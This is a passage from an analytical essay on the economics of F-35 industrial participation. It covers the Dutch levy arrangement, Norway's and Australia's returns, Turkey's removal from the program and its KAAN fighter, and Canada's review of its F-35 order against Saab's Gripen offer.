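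All three suppliers offered work to Dutch firms. The Eurofighter group asked for €150 million toward further development and offered orders that could eventually equal the purchase price, about €7 billion. France asked for €350 million and guaranteed orders up to the purchase price. Both offers were based on the Netherlands buying 100 aircraft, which the cabinet considered unrealistic. Lockheed Martin wrote that Dutch firms could expect $8.8 billion of work if their quality and prices were competitive. It based that figure on production of 6,000 F-35s, almost twice the number now expected.

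The Dutch government's economic planning bureau advised against joining. CPB (2001) concluded that participation would cost more than a later purchase and narrow the government's options, and that most of the extra work would displace activity elsewhere in the country. An official from the Dutch economics ministry told the Pentagon that the development phase was "for the benefit of industry" and that the Netherlands could simply have bought the aircraft in 2012.

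### The 2002 calculation

The Dutch cabinet compared paying to join the F-35's development phase with buying the same aircraft later, assuming that the country would buy 85 in either case. Joining cost $800 million, spread over 2002 to 2012. In return, the Netherlands would avoid development charges and administrative fees and collect royalties on sales outside the partnership.

The payments came years before the benefits, so the cabinet converted both to present value, which gives less weight to money that arrives later. At a real interest rate of 4 percent, €100 saved in twenty years counts as about €46 today. The figures are in 2001 prices.

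| Item | Present value (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Contribution to development | −651 |
| Development charges avoided | +165 |
| Administrative fees avoided | +142 |
| Royalties | +111 |
| Gap | −233 |
| Levy on Dutch firms' F-35 turnover | +191 |
| One-time payment by the economics ministry | +42 |
| Balance | 0 |

The letter misprints the gap as €223 million, but the items add up to €233 million, the figure CPB (2002) gives in its review of the calculation. To close most of it, aerospace firms agreed to pay the state 3.5 percent of their turnover from F-35 production. They would also repay the ministry's €42 million later, so that participation would cost taxpayers nothing. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer that she knew of no other partner that charged its firms for F-35 work.

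The balance depended on several forecasts. If the Netherlands bought 60 aircraft instead of 85, the gap would grow by €80 million, because part of the saving came from each aircraft bought. A world total of 5,000 aircraft instead of 4,500 would shrink the gap by €50 million. The cabinet valued the dollar at €1.15 and estimated that a change of €0.10 would change the result by only €20 million. It assumed a later buyer would pay half the normal development charge. If the United States insisted on three-quarters, joining would look €85 million better. The two sides agreed to recalculate the levy in 2008, when they would know more.

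### The planning bureau's objections

CPB agreed that the levy improved the deal. If the firms had offered as much as they could afford, their offer also showed what participation was worth to them, which is otherwise hard to observe. But the state was still lending them money, because it paid the Americans first and the firms repaid it over decades, and only if the work arrived. The loan carried the low interest rate available to governments, and CPB valued this hidden interest subsidy at about €55 million on the cabinet's assumptions.

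CPB described an alternative in which the firms would pay the Americans themselves and receive all the discounts and royalties, while the state remained free to buy as many aircraft as it liked. The firms would agree only if they expected to gain, and taxpayers would carry no risk. But the firms could not pay up front, and CPB noted that no bank would have lent to them on the state's terms.

The levy was also weaker evidence of the work's value than it appeared, because firms that expected to renegotiate it could promise more than the work was worth to them. A 2003 Pentagon study, quoted in Defense Industry Daily, found that many of the firms were confident the government would relax or repeal the levy in 2008.

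The cabinet and CPB disagreed most about jobs. The Dutch aerospace agency, NIVR, forecast 43,000 person-years of skilled work over almost four decades, or roughly 1,100 jobs at a time. CPB assumed that all these workers would otherwise have had other jobs. The cabinet replied that the country could train more engineers in advance. CPB answered that students who chose aerospace would mostly come from other technical courses. It held to this view in *Werkgelegenheidseffecten deelname JSF programma* (2009), which found that the program would move jobs around and have little or no effect on their number. CPB left open the possibility that the work would make people more productive, which is the better argument for the program in a country with few unemployed engineers.

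### How the levy tripled and then fell

The levy rate is the amount firms must cover divided by the present value of their expected turnover. The turnover figures for 2002 and 2008 below follow from the rate and the amount. The other figures come from the minister's account of the settlement in the Tweede Kamer's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2010).

| Stage | Firms must cover (€ million) | Expected turnover (€ million) | Levy (%) |
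|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2002 | 191 | 5,457 | 3.5 |
| State's recalculation, November 2008 | 302 | 2,993 | 10.09 |
| Arbitrators' ruling, 2009 | 157.1 | 3,497 | 4.49 |
| Settlement, 2010 | 105 | 3,497 | 3.0 (average) |

The fall in the dollar explains most of the change by 2008. The state now valued future dollars at €0.65 instead of €1.15, which cut the euro value of the firms' American contracts by 43 percent. At the old rate, the turnover expected in 2008 would have been worth about €5.3 billion, close to the 2002 figure. The cheaper dollar reduced the discounts, royalties and turnover, but not what the state paid to join. To protect itself against a rising dollar, the state had fixed the price of the dollars for its contribution in advance, at about €1.06 each.

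The firms went to arbitration in December 2008 and asked for a levy of zero. The three arbitrators decided that the 2002 agreement required the average market exchange rate on the dates the state had paid, about €0.82 per dollar, rather than the rate the state had fixed. That cut the gap by €145 million, as the minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Behoeftestelling vervanging F-16* (2009). The arbitrators also required NIVR to count income from supporting the Dutch air force's aircraft as part of the expected turnover.

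The firms said that even a levy of 4.49 percent would make F-35 contracts unprofitable. They had a reason to exaggerate, but the F-35's main contractors did not allow suppliers to add the levy to their prices, so it came out of their profits. The state settled for an average of 3 percent, starting at 2 percent and rising later. The economics and defense ministries would make up the remaining €52.1 million by cutting other spending on aviation and industry. The minister said this had no consequences for taxpayers, although it took money from those programs. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer (2010), an opposition member called the settlement a gift to the spoiled children of the aerospace industry.

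The firms soon objected to the planned increases as well. Since 2015 they have paid a flat 2 percent on a wider range of work, and they will pay until 2062 instead of 2052, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Remittances paid to the Dutch state by Dutch aerospace companies*. In principle they still owe €105 million in present value. By the end of 2024 the state had received €32.5 million from the levy and €27.8 million in royalties, not adjusted for inflation or interest.

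### What joining cost the country

The levy moves money between Dutch firms and Dutch taxpayers, so a calculation for the whole country can leave it out. The €302 million gap from 2008 is the best starting point, because it is calculated at the exchange rate the state actually paid. The minister's 2009 letter lists two benefits that the 2002 agreement had ignored, together worth about €150 million in present value. The Netherlands could share operational testing with other partners instead of running its own program, and it would not pay the extra that foreign sellers usually charge to cover offsets. These benefits reduce the gap to about €150 million.

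The Netherlands is also buying fewer aircraft than the 85 it assumed. It ordered 37 in 2013 and has since raised the total to 57. The cabinet estimated an extra cost of €80 million for 25 fewer aircraft, so a reduction of 28 adds about €90 million. Joining therefore cost roughly €240 million more than waiting. It paid off if about 7 percent of the expected €3.5 billion in turnover was net gain to the Dutch economy. If turnover shrinks in line with a world total of 3,100 aircraft instead of 4,500, the required share is about 10 percent.

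This is much less demanding than the 44 percent the F-16 arrangement required. But a later purchase would normally have brought offset orders worth the full price of the aircraft, so only the gain beyond those orders counts. If CPB was right that F-35 work mostly displaced equally good work, the Netherlands probably lost a modest amount by joining. A small productivity improvement would reverse that result.

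Dutch firms had won about $3.17 billion of contracts by the end of 2023, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Jaarlijkse voortgangsrapportage 2024*, or about $4 for each dollar of the original contribution. The ministry thinks production turnover could pass $9 billion by about 2045. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *JSF-related contracts for Dutch aerospace companies* warns that official reports of such contracts have included orders that were not firm. Suppliers worked on one-year contracts, backed by longer framework agreements that were not legally binding, so a firm could buy machines for a decade of work and lose that work the following year. The Tweede Kamer's *Monitoring verwerving Joint Strike Fighter* (2009) records that the auditors also could not check the turnover forecast behind the 2008 levy, because NIVR kept the firms' data confidential.

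### Norway's threat and its missile

Norway joined partly to keep its F-16 parts makers busy. In April 2004, the Norwegian parliament threatened to abandon the program because it was disappointed with the contracts Norwegian firms had won, according to Kapstein. The threat was plausible because Norway could choose among several foreign fighters. Norway later held a competition, but Defense Industry Daily reported that the Eurofighter's makers withdrew in December 2007 amid rumors that they thought the result was already decided. Norway chose the F-35 in 2008.

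Norway also wanted a different kind of return, the integration of a Norwegian missile on the F-35. Kongsberg was developing the Joint Strike Missile, an anti-ship and land-attack weapon small enough to fit inside the F-35's weapons bay, where it does not reduce the aircraft's stealth. In 2012, before ordering its main fleet, Norway obtained American support for integrating the missile. Japan, Australia and the US Air Force have since ordered it.

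The missile is probably worth more to Norway per dollar of sales than parts are. A firm that makes F-35 parts works to Lockheed Martin's design and can lose the order to a cheaper rival, whereas Kongsberg owns the missile's design and can sell it to any F-35 user that Norway's export rules allow. The work also maintains Norway's ability to design a complete weapon. But Norway had to pay much of the development cost and risk finding no other buyers. Britain's long wait for Meteor to be integrated on the F-35 suggests that Norway did well to settle its own missile's integration while it still had an order to place.

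### Australia's early decision

Australia was preparing a competition to replace its fighters, and several European and American companies were getting ready to bid, when John Howard's government announced in June 2002 that it would join the F-35 program. By choosing before the companies had made full offers, Australia gave up its best chance to compare their prices and industrial packages and lost the bargaining power that Norway kept for another six years. The Netherlands also chose in 2002, but only after receiving improved proposals from three suppliers.

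Joining early let Australian firms compete for contracts while Lockheed Martin was still choosing suppliers. In 2018 Australian ministers put the value of these contracts at more than A$1 billion, and several years later at more than A$4 billion. Marand, an engineering company in Melbourne, makes vertical tails for the F-35, and Quickstep makes composite parts.

### Repair work

A supplier earns production income only while Lockheed Martin is building aircraft. The Dutch defense ministry expects production to continue until after 2045, but air forces will probably fly the F-35 into the 2080s. Throughout that time they will need firms to repair radios, pumps, landing gear and thousands of other items.

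A regional repair workshop's income depends on how much the aircraft fly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 F-35s in one region each fly 200 hours a year, and that a certain part needs repair every 1,000 hours. The workshop then does 120 repairs a year. At $20,000 each, it earns $2.4 million a year, or $96 million over 40 years. If the part costs $100,000 new, that equals the income from making 960 new parts.

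In November 2016 the F-35 program office first assigned component repair work outside the United States, covering 65 of the aircraft's 774 repairable components, including ejection seats, landing gear and electrical parts. Britain received 48, the Netherlands 14 and Australia three, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DoD Assigns F-35 Component MRO, Upgrade Workloads to Partner Nations*. Norway received none in this round, but Aviation Week reported that the office would assign the other 709 components within three years. The number of components is a poor measure of the work's value, since one ejection seat can bring in more work than several small valves.

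Woensdrecht air base in the Netherlands now hosts engine and component repair and a warehouse of spare parts for F-35s in Europe. In February 2024 a Dutch court ordered the state to stop supplying Israel from the warehouse, and the state appealed. A country that stores other air forces' parts can interrupt their supply, even if, as in this case, it is not engaged in hold-up, and the United States has to consider that when deciding where to place such work.

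### Checking contract claims against American records

Governments have good reason to announce large totals, and the firms' contracts are usually confidential. Outsiders can still check some of the claims, because US agencies must publish contracts and subcontracts worth more than $25,000. *Global Production of the Israeli F-35I Joint Strike Fighter* (Gallagher, 2025), a study for the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, used these records to trace who makes parts for Israel's F-35s. Gallagher identified six large F-35 production contracts, downloaded the subcontracts filed under each, and added them up by the supplier's country. There were more than 36,000 subcontracts, worth over $41.5 billion.

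The table compares each country's part of that total with its part of an expected 3,100 aircraft.

| Country | Recorded subcontracts ($ million) | Share of recorded subcontracts (%) | Aircraft ordered or planned | Share of 3,100 aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 890 | 2.1 | 57 | 1.8 |
| Norway | 499 | 1.2 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Australia | 65 | 0.2 | 72 | 2.3 |

By this measure the Netherlands did slightly better than it would have under guaranteed return, Norway did somewhat worse, and Australia won almost nothing. The Dutch government's total of $3.17 billion is more than three times the amount in Gallagher's data, but this does not prove that the government exaggerated, because the data leave out development work, the first seven production batches, separate support contracts and the engine. They also leave out Norway's missile sales.

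The most misleading omission is work further down the supply chain, since the records show only the firms that Lockheed Martin pays directly. Marand makes its tails for BAE Systems, so the money appears as a British subcontract, and Quickstep's parts for the American company Northrop Grumman appear as American work. The records therefore understate Australia's share, and they overstate Britain's to the extent that British firms pass work on. Luxembourg also appears in the data, although it has no formal part in the program, and Gallagher could not explain why.

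British firms hold 16.2 percent of the recorded subcontracts, but this does not confirm the claim that they make at least 15 percent of each F-35. The subcontract total excludes the work that Lockheed Martin does itself, so 16.2 percent of the subcontracts amounts to less than 16.2 percent of the aircraft.

The records are better for checking a specific claim than a national total. If a minister announces that Lockheed Martin has given a local firm a $20 million production contract, anyone can search the records for it, but a missing entry may only mean that the firm is working for another supplier.

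Dutch auditors could request information that is not in the public record, but their total for development orders still differed widely from the industry's. According to Defense Industry Daily, the auditors counted about $310 million, while Stork, the owner of Fokker's surviving businesses, put the figure at $700 million and the government had projected $800 million.

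## Turkey: a partner removed from the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35's development in 2002 at the same level as Norway and Australia, and its firms won work they expected to last for decades. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the program for buying a Russian air defense system. Turkey is the only partner to have lost its work share this way. Unlike Norway and Australia, it was also developing its own fighter, which it had started while still a partner in good standing.

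### What Turkey paid and what its firms made

Turkey pledged $175 million toward development and planned to buy 100 aircraft. It later made payments toward the aircraft, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has put the total at $1.4 billion.

By June 2019 Turkish firms were making 937 F-35 parts, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019). Many of these went into the landing gear and center fuselage, and about 400 had no other manufacturer. The Washington Examiner's *Lockheed* reported that ten Turkish suppliers shared more than $1 billion of assigned work.

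The Pentagon projected that Turkey would have received over $9 billion more over the life of the program. That is more than $50 of revenue for each dollar of its development pledge, well above the $5 to $40 in early estimates for partners. But the $9 billion was a forecast of revenue, not profit, and the Pentagon published it when it wanted the penalty to look severe.

### The S-400 and the American warnings

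The United States had been negotiating to sell Turkey its Patriot air defense system since 2009, but Turkey wanted more technology and production work than the United States would share. In early 2017, Turkish officials began publicly discussing the Russian S-400.

American officials objected that an S-400 radar operating near F-35s for a long time could gather enough data to help Russia detect them. Congress acted before the Pentagon did. Senator James Lankford (2021) recounts in a letter to the defense secretary that he introduced a bill in April 2018 to stop the transfer of F-35s to Turkey. Later that year, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for Turkey's removal.

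In June 2019 the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that Turkey would not receive the F-35 if it accepted the S-400, and gave it until July 31 to change course. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said all the American steps were reversible. The first S-400 equipment arrived on July 12, according to Janes, and the United States announced Turkey's removal five days later. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the security claim baseless and complained that Washington had ignored a proposal for a working group with NATO.

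Turkey therefore risked $9 billion of future work and 100 stealth fighters for the S-400 air defense system. Its government may have cared more about that system and showing independence from Washington than about the F-35. It may also have doubted that the United States would expel a country that made so many parts. In that case the work share made Turkey less cautious, the opposite of what a seller would want.

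### Replacing the suppliers

The Pentagon had begun looking for other suppliers about six months before Shanahan's letter. It then stopped giving Turkey new work and moved the existing work to replacement suppliers as they became ready. The figures below come from the Pentagon's June 2019 announcement and two GAO reports. GAO's count of 1,005 parts covers the airframe and engine.

| Date | Progress |
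|---|---|
| June 2019 | 937 parts made in Turkey, about 400 of them nowhere else |
| December 2019 | New suppliers identified for all 1,005 parts, with about 15 parts below the required production rate |
| March 2020 | Deadline for new orders to Turkish firms |
| December 2020 | New suppliers qualified for 95 percent of aircraft parts and 76 percent of engine parts |
| 2022 | Planned end of Turkish deliveries |

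Finding new suppliers took less time than getting them into full production. Each had to pass tests of its parts and then reach the required production rate, which Lockheed Martin expected to take more than a year. About a tenth of the new suppliers had never worked on the F-35. The program was already short of parts before Turkey's removal. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) reports that monthly shortages rose from 875 in July 2018 to over 8,000 in July 2019.

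The Pentagon originally planned to finish by March 2020. To avoid delays and extra cost, it instead let Lockheed Martin accept Turkish parts for all aircraft through production lot 14, with deliveries scheduled through 2022. Lankford complained that this undermined the message to Turkey and said existing subcontractors could double their output immediately. But a quarter of the engine parts were still awaiting qualification at the end of 2020, so the Pentagon had good reason to be cautious.

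Estimates of the cost vary widely. In July 2019 Lord put it at $500 million to $600 million, according to Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019). The March 2021 edition of GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that the program estimated $108 million for establishing the new suppliers but had not yet negotiated with them. GAO does not reconcile the two figures, which may cover different work. Even $600 million is only 0.15 percent of the $398 billion the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing and buying the aircraft.

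Neither estimate covers everything. A program official told GAO that the new suppliers' parts might cost more. The Pentagon also asked to take $206 million for the transition from an F-35 spare parts account, TWZ reported, although a shortage of spares was already grounding aircraft. But most of the work went to Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Turkish F-35*, so American firms gained much of what Turkish firms lost.

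### The aircraft and the money

Lockheed Martin had already completed several F-35s for Turkey, and they stayed in the United States, where Turkish pilots had been training. GAO reported that nothing Turkey had paid for would go to Turkey. The program planned to store the finished aircraft and find other uses for the materials. In July 2020 the Pentagon bought eight aircraft originally meant for Turkey, along with six others, for $861.7 million, or about $62 million each, a price that probably excludes engines.

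Turkey had no strong legal remedy. Turkish officials argued that the 2006 production agreement contained no provision for expelling a partner, but the agreement, like other American agreements of this kind, left disputes to consultation between the governments and ruled out courts and tribunals. In 2021 Erdoğan said that Washington had suggested supplying F-16s in return for the money Turkey had put into the F-35 program. In December 2026 Turkey's defense ministry still listed "fairly resolving issues related to the F-35 program" among its aims.

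Turkey lost the aircraft as well as the work, a possibility the compensation test omits. The test applies p, the chance that the seller keeps its promise, only to the work, and treats S, the saving from buying a foreign aircraft, as certain. In the invented example used to introduce the test, S was $8 billion and the promised work was worth $1 billion after allowing for the risk of non-delivery. A 10 percent chance of losing the whole saving would reduce the expected saving by $800 million, nearly as much as the work was worth.

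### Who could hold up whom

Turkey and the F-35 program could each have used the other's dependence to extract better terms, which is known as hold-up. Turkey's position was strongest in mid-2019, when it was the only source of about 400 parts. The program was building 141 aircraft that year, at roughly $80 million each, so stopping production for a month would have delayed almost $1 billion worth of aircraft. The program would have received them eventually, but a stoppage of several months could have cost it more than replacing the suppliers.

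Turkey did not withhold parts. In May 2020 the head of its defense procurement agency, İsmail Demir, said that Turkish companies were still producing and delivering them. If they had stopped, they would have lost their remaining orders, and Turkey would have been much less likely to be readmitted. Turkey's bargaining power also shrank each time a new supplier qualified. Its place in the supply chain prolonged its exit by more than two years but did not prevent it.

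The United States used Turkey's dependence on the F-35 to demand that it give up an unrelated weapon. Whether this was hold-up depends on whether the S-400 really endangered the F-35. The American concern was probably sincere, because Washington gave up an order for 100 aircraft, paid to replace the Turkish suppliers, and never asked Turkey for a higher price or a smaller share of the work. Lord also said that the other partners supported the suspension.

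Turkey had more to lose than the United States. If a fifth of the $9 billion in work would have been net gain, losing the work alone cost Turkey $1.8 billion, at least three times what the United States expected to pay to replace Turkish firms. Turkey also had no other stealth fighter to buy from an ally. Yet the threat of removal did not stop it from taking the S-400.

### KAAN

Turkey's national fighter, KAAN, is a twin-engine stealth aircraft made by Turkish Aerospace Industries. Turkey decided to develop a national fighter in December 2010, long before its removal from the F-35 program, although *Turkey’s answer to the US F-35 hits key milestone* (Khollam, 2026) describes KAAN as emerging after the removal. In January 2017, BAE Systems agreed to help design the aircraft. At the time, Turkey still planned to buy 100 F-35s and to replace its F-16s with its own fighter.

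F-35 work therefore did not dissuade Turkey from starting a national fighter program. The United States had not made the work conditional on Turkey forgoing one. The work may have helped the program, because Turkish Aerospace gained manufacturing experience by building center fuselages for the F-35, as it had earlier by assembling F-16s under license. But making parts to another company's design is very different from designing a whole fighter, and Turkey turned to a British company for help with the design.

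KAAN is still at an early stage. A demonstrator flew twice in 2024, for 13 and 14 minutes. The company hoped to fly it again by October 2025, according to Yaylali's *Vendor vows to hasten Turkey’s fifth-generation ‘Kaan’ fighter plane* (2025). A year later, the Turkish press still listed only two flights. P1, a prototype closer to the production aircraft, began taxi tests on July 31, 2026, and the company then planned to fly it within two months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Two KAAN prototypes set to fly by year-end* (2026). By the end of October the target had moved to the end of the year, and in late November Yeni Akit's *Dünyanın gözü Kahramankazan'a çevrildi* (2026) still described the flight as upcoming.

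The company plans six prototypes and wants to start deliveries in late 2028, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *KAAN prototype’s first flight targeted by year-end* (2026). That schedule looks optimistic, since the F-35 took more than eight years to go from first flight to first operational squadron.

KAAN also depends on the United States for its engines. The prototypes use the General Electric F110, which also powers Turkey's F-16s. Turkey has received ten, enough for five aircraft. It plans to use the F110 in the first 20 to 40 production aircraft, which would take 40 to 80 engines, before switching to a Turkish engine still in development. In September 2025 the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said that Congress was holding up the export licenses. Like Israel's Lavi, KAAN offers less autonomy than its national design suggests.

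Turkey's removal from the F-35 program probably made its national fighter, KAAN, a higher priority, though it did not cause the KAAN program. Without F-35s, KAAN became Turkey's main route to a stealth fighter, and the American sanctions that followed the S-400 purchase strengthened the case for making weapons at home. If 100 F-35s had still been on the way, a Turkish government short of money might have delayed KAAN, much as Britain waited 13 years to announce another crewed combat aircraft. Even with the higher priority, KAAN has not quickly become usable. Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighters from Britain in October 2025 and is also trying to buy more F-16s.

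### Talks about readmission

On December 1, 2026, President Donald Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its Russian S-400s and that the United States would provide Turkey with the F-35 (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). A 2019 American law bars Turkey from buying the aircraft or rejoining the program while it has the S-400. The two countries' defense ministers had met at the Pentagon the day before Trump's statement.

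Turkey has not confirmed the agreement. Two days after Trump spoke, Turkish defense ministry officials said only that talks on the F-35, sanctions and F-16s would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the ministers had discussed where to send the S-400s. Some reports named the United Arab Emirates, but neither government has confirmed a destination. Greece's defense minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied that Saudi Arabia might take them, according to Satam's *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (2026).

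Even if Turkey gives up the S-400s, it may get the aircraft without recovering much of the work. Other firms now make the parts Turkish firms used to make, and under the program's contracting rules they can expect to keep that work if they perform well. To restore Turkey's old share, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney would have to take orders away from those firms or from their own factories.

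## Canada's F-35 review and the rival Swedish offer

Canada may choose to reduce its part in the F-35 program, whereas Turkey lost its work because the United States removed it. Canada joined the program in 1997, and its firms won contracts for about twenty years before the government decided to buy the aircraft. It has since put most of its order under review, while the Swedish company Saab offers to assemble another fighter, the Gripen E, in Canada. Canada has had no national fighter program since it cancelled the Arrow in 1959, so it is choosing between two foreign aircraft, and the promised work is in effect a discount on the purchase.

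### Paying first and choosing later

Canada paid US$10 million to join the F-35's concept phase in 1997 and committed US$150 million to its development in 2002, according to Army Recognition. GAO's figure for development is US$100 million, which excludes contributions in kind. The 2006 production agreement was expected to cost Canada more than half a billion dollars through 2051. None of this obliged Canada to buy any F-35s. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal in 2006 that the eight foreign partners had said they intended to buy 710 of the aircraft, but that signing the agreement would not commit them to do so.

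In July 2010 the Canadian government announced that it would buy F-35s, then shelved the plan after the auditor general criticized how it made the decision. Canadian firms kept winning F-35 work. By mid-2012, 72 of them had secured US$438 million in contracts, according to Industry Canada's *Canadian Industrial Participation in the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program*. The total passed US$2 billion in 2021, when Canada had paid US$613 million, CKOM reported. It reached US$3.3 billion by January 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Future Fighter Capability Project*.

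The defense department spent about C$1 billion on the partnership between 1997 and 2023, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Delivering Canada's Future Fighter Jet Capability* (2026). At early 2025 exchange rates, Canadian firms had won nearly C$5 of work for each dollar spent, close to the bottom of the range partners had expected. If about a fifth of that revenue was net gain, the work alone covered the payments, which also secured a discount on the aircraft.

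In 2012, estimates given to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada put the potential value of F-35 work for Canadian firms at US$9.77 billion, but US$9.33 billion of that was for opportunities the firms had not yet won. By January 2025, about a third of the total had materialized. The program still has decades to run, so the work may still reach the estimated value.

### Best value against guaranteed benefits

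Canada normally expects a foreign arms supplier to do business in the country equal to the value of its contract. The F-35 partners had agreed to forgo such offsets and let their firms compete for work under the best-value rule. The two policies conflicted when Canada opened a competition for 88 fighters in December 2017, because the F-35 was competing against aircraft whose makers could guarantee work to Canadian firms.

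Canada responded by requiring every bidder to offer industrial "targets" equal to the contract value and giving the most points to those who backed them with contractual guarantees, according to Canadian Defence Review's *FFCP*. Lockheed Martin could therefore bid without a guarantee, but at a disadvantage on that part of the score. The French and British governments withdrew their aircraft before the bids were due. By December 2021 only the F-35 and the Gripen were left, and in March 2022 Canada ranked the F-35 first, presumably on capability and cost, despite its weaker industrial guarantee.

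Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney then signed Economic Benefits Arrangements with Canada, which the government expects to help Canadian firms keep their existing production contracts. That is less than an offset equal to the purchase price, and in November 2025 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said that the industrial benefits of the F-35 deal were "not enough".

### The review

Canada announced its agreement to buy 88 F-35As on January 9, 2023, and was the last partner to commit to the aircraft. It estimated the cost at C$19 billion, including new buildings at two air bases, and has since raised the estimate to C$27.7 billion. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a review on March 14, 2025, after President Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and talked of making Canada an American state. The review covers operational needs, industrial benefits, partnerships, and the alternatives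 and how soon they could arrive, according to a defense department briefing in the Government of Canada's *House Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The options include a mixed fleet.

Ministers treat the first 16 aircraft as settled, although Canada had not paid for all of them when the review began. At the end of March 2025 it had committed C$935 million to the US government for the first four aircraft and for the parts that take longest to make for another eight. In early 2026 the broadcaster CBC reported that Canada was also making early payments for 14 aircraft beyond the 16 (Defence Industry Europe, *Canada makes payments for 14 additional F-35 jets*). The defense department would not confirm this. Such payments hold a place in the production schedule and would make it easier to reach a fleet of 30. In June, industry sources said the government was considering a mixed fleet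 of F-35s and Gripens that could exceed 88 aircraft (Charron, 2026, *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*).

Canada's air force received its first two F-35s in late October 2026, at the base in Arizona where its pilots will train. On October 29, Defense Minister David McGuinty said the rest of the order was still under review and that the government would take all the time it needed (The Canadian Press, *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets*, 2026). Buckby had noted earlier that month, in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026), that the review has no deadline. The government had not announced a decision by November 12, when Teige wrote in *Canada Weighs Gripen* (2026) that the Swedish offer could still reshape the rest of the fleet.

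### The two offers

Saab wants a third Gripen assembly line, after those in Sweden and Brazil, to meet foreign demand. Its chief executive, Micael Johansson, said on August 22, 2026, that an order for at least 40 aircraft would justify putting the line in Canada, according to *Sorry, F-35* (Buckby, 2026). The Montreal company CAE would train the pilots and run the simulators under an agreement announced in July. The companies say this would keep critical mission systems information under Canadian control (Ritchie, 2026, *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada*). *Saab expands Canadian partnerships in bid for Gripen fighter contract* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Saab signed arrangements with several large Canadian aerospace firms in late October.

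| | F-35 | Gripen E |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 88 agreed, 16 firm | At least 40 for a Canadian assembly line |
| Main work | Parts for every F-35 built, plus some repair | Final assembly, engine overhaul, pilot training |
| Canadian firms | More than 30 with current contracts | About 10 main partners and 250 suppliers |
| Market | About 3,100 aircraft worldwide | Canada's order, plus exports that Saab hopes to win |
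| Status | US$3.3 billion in contracts by January 2025 | A proposal that depends on a Canadian order |

Most of Canada's F-35 work is for aircraft that other countries are buying. Each F-35 contains C$3.6 million of Canadian parts according to the defense department, or C$3.2 million according to Lockheed Martin's *Powering Canada's Aerospace Future* (2026). That is about 3 percent of the price of a US$80 million aircraft. Canada's order of 88 is 2.8 percent of the planned total of 3,100, so Canadian firms have won by competing roughly the share they would have received if work were guaranteed in proportion to purchases. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 1,270 aircraft by January 2026. If it builds the other 1,830 or so with the same Canadian content, they will bring Canadian firms C$5.9 billion to C$6.6 billion of orders, of which at most about C$320 million will be for Canada's own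 aircraft.

Saab's offer would provide more visible work and spread it more widely across Canada. The company estimates that half of the work on the Gripen and its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft would go to Quebec, 26 percent to Ontario, 14 percent to western Canada and 10 percent to the Atlantic provinces. But Johansson has said that a Canadian production center would take three to five years to set up. If Canada ordered in early 2027, the line would be ready between 2030 and 2032, the year Canada plans to retire its last CF-18 fighters. A mixed fleet would also need two training systems and two stocks of parts, and the air force had filled only about 70 percent of its fighter pilot positions in late 2025.

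### What the job figures count

| Jobs | Who produced the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 a year | Canadian government | Direct and indirect jobs over 25 years from buying 88 F-35s and supporting them initially |
| 6,000 | Saab | The offer in its losing bid |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | Saab | Direct and indirect jobs from Gripen production, support and research, including exports |
| 12,600 | Saab | 9,000 Gripen jobs and 3,600 GlobalEye jobs |

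The F-35 figure comes from Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada finalizes agreement to purchase new fighter jets* (2023), which says the purchase has the "potential" to contribute that many jobs and C$425 million a year to the economy. The defense department's later briefing says it could "maintain" 3,300 jobs, so at least some of those jobs already exist. A smaller order would presumably support fewer.

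Saab has not published the method behind its job figures. The industry department told reporters it had no details on how Saab reached 10,000, according to Global News' *Industry experts question Saab's pitch to bring 10,000 jobs to Canada*. CBC found that the largest figure, 12,600 jobs, requires Canada to buy 72 Gripens and six GlobalEyes, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Saab links 12,600 Canadian jobs to proposed purchase of 72 Gripen fighters*. Meier, writing for Air Data News, gives the split between the two aircraft and says the plan includes production for export, with Ukraine as a possible customer. The 10,000 figure should therefore not be attributed to the minimum order of 40.

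Richard Shimooka, an analyst who favors the F-35, called the figure of 10,000 jobs "completely unrealistic" and said it exceeded the workforce of Saab's aircraft business in Sweden. Ugurhan Berkok, a defense economist at Canada's Royal Military College, thought it was very high for a defense sector that employs about 60,000 people, but perhaps possible later. James Bezan, the opposition's defense critic, said Brazil's partnership with Saab had produced only several hundred jobs. Johansson had said in November 2025 that production takes a long time to build up, and that Brazil had yet to deliver its first aircraft.

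A rough calculation from the government's F-35 figures gives C$129,000 of economic output per job. At that rate, 9,000 Gripen jobs would need C$1.16 billion of output a year, or C$29 billion over 25 years, which is more than the C$27.7 billion Canada has budgeted for the F-35 purchase. Sustaining that many jobs "for decades", as Johansson put it, would depend mostly on export orders that Saab would first have to win.

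### Whether a smaller order would cost Canada its F-35 work

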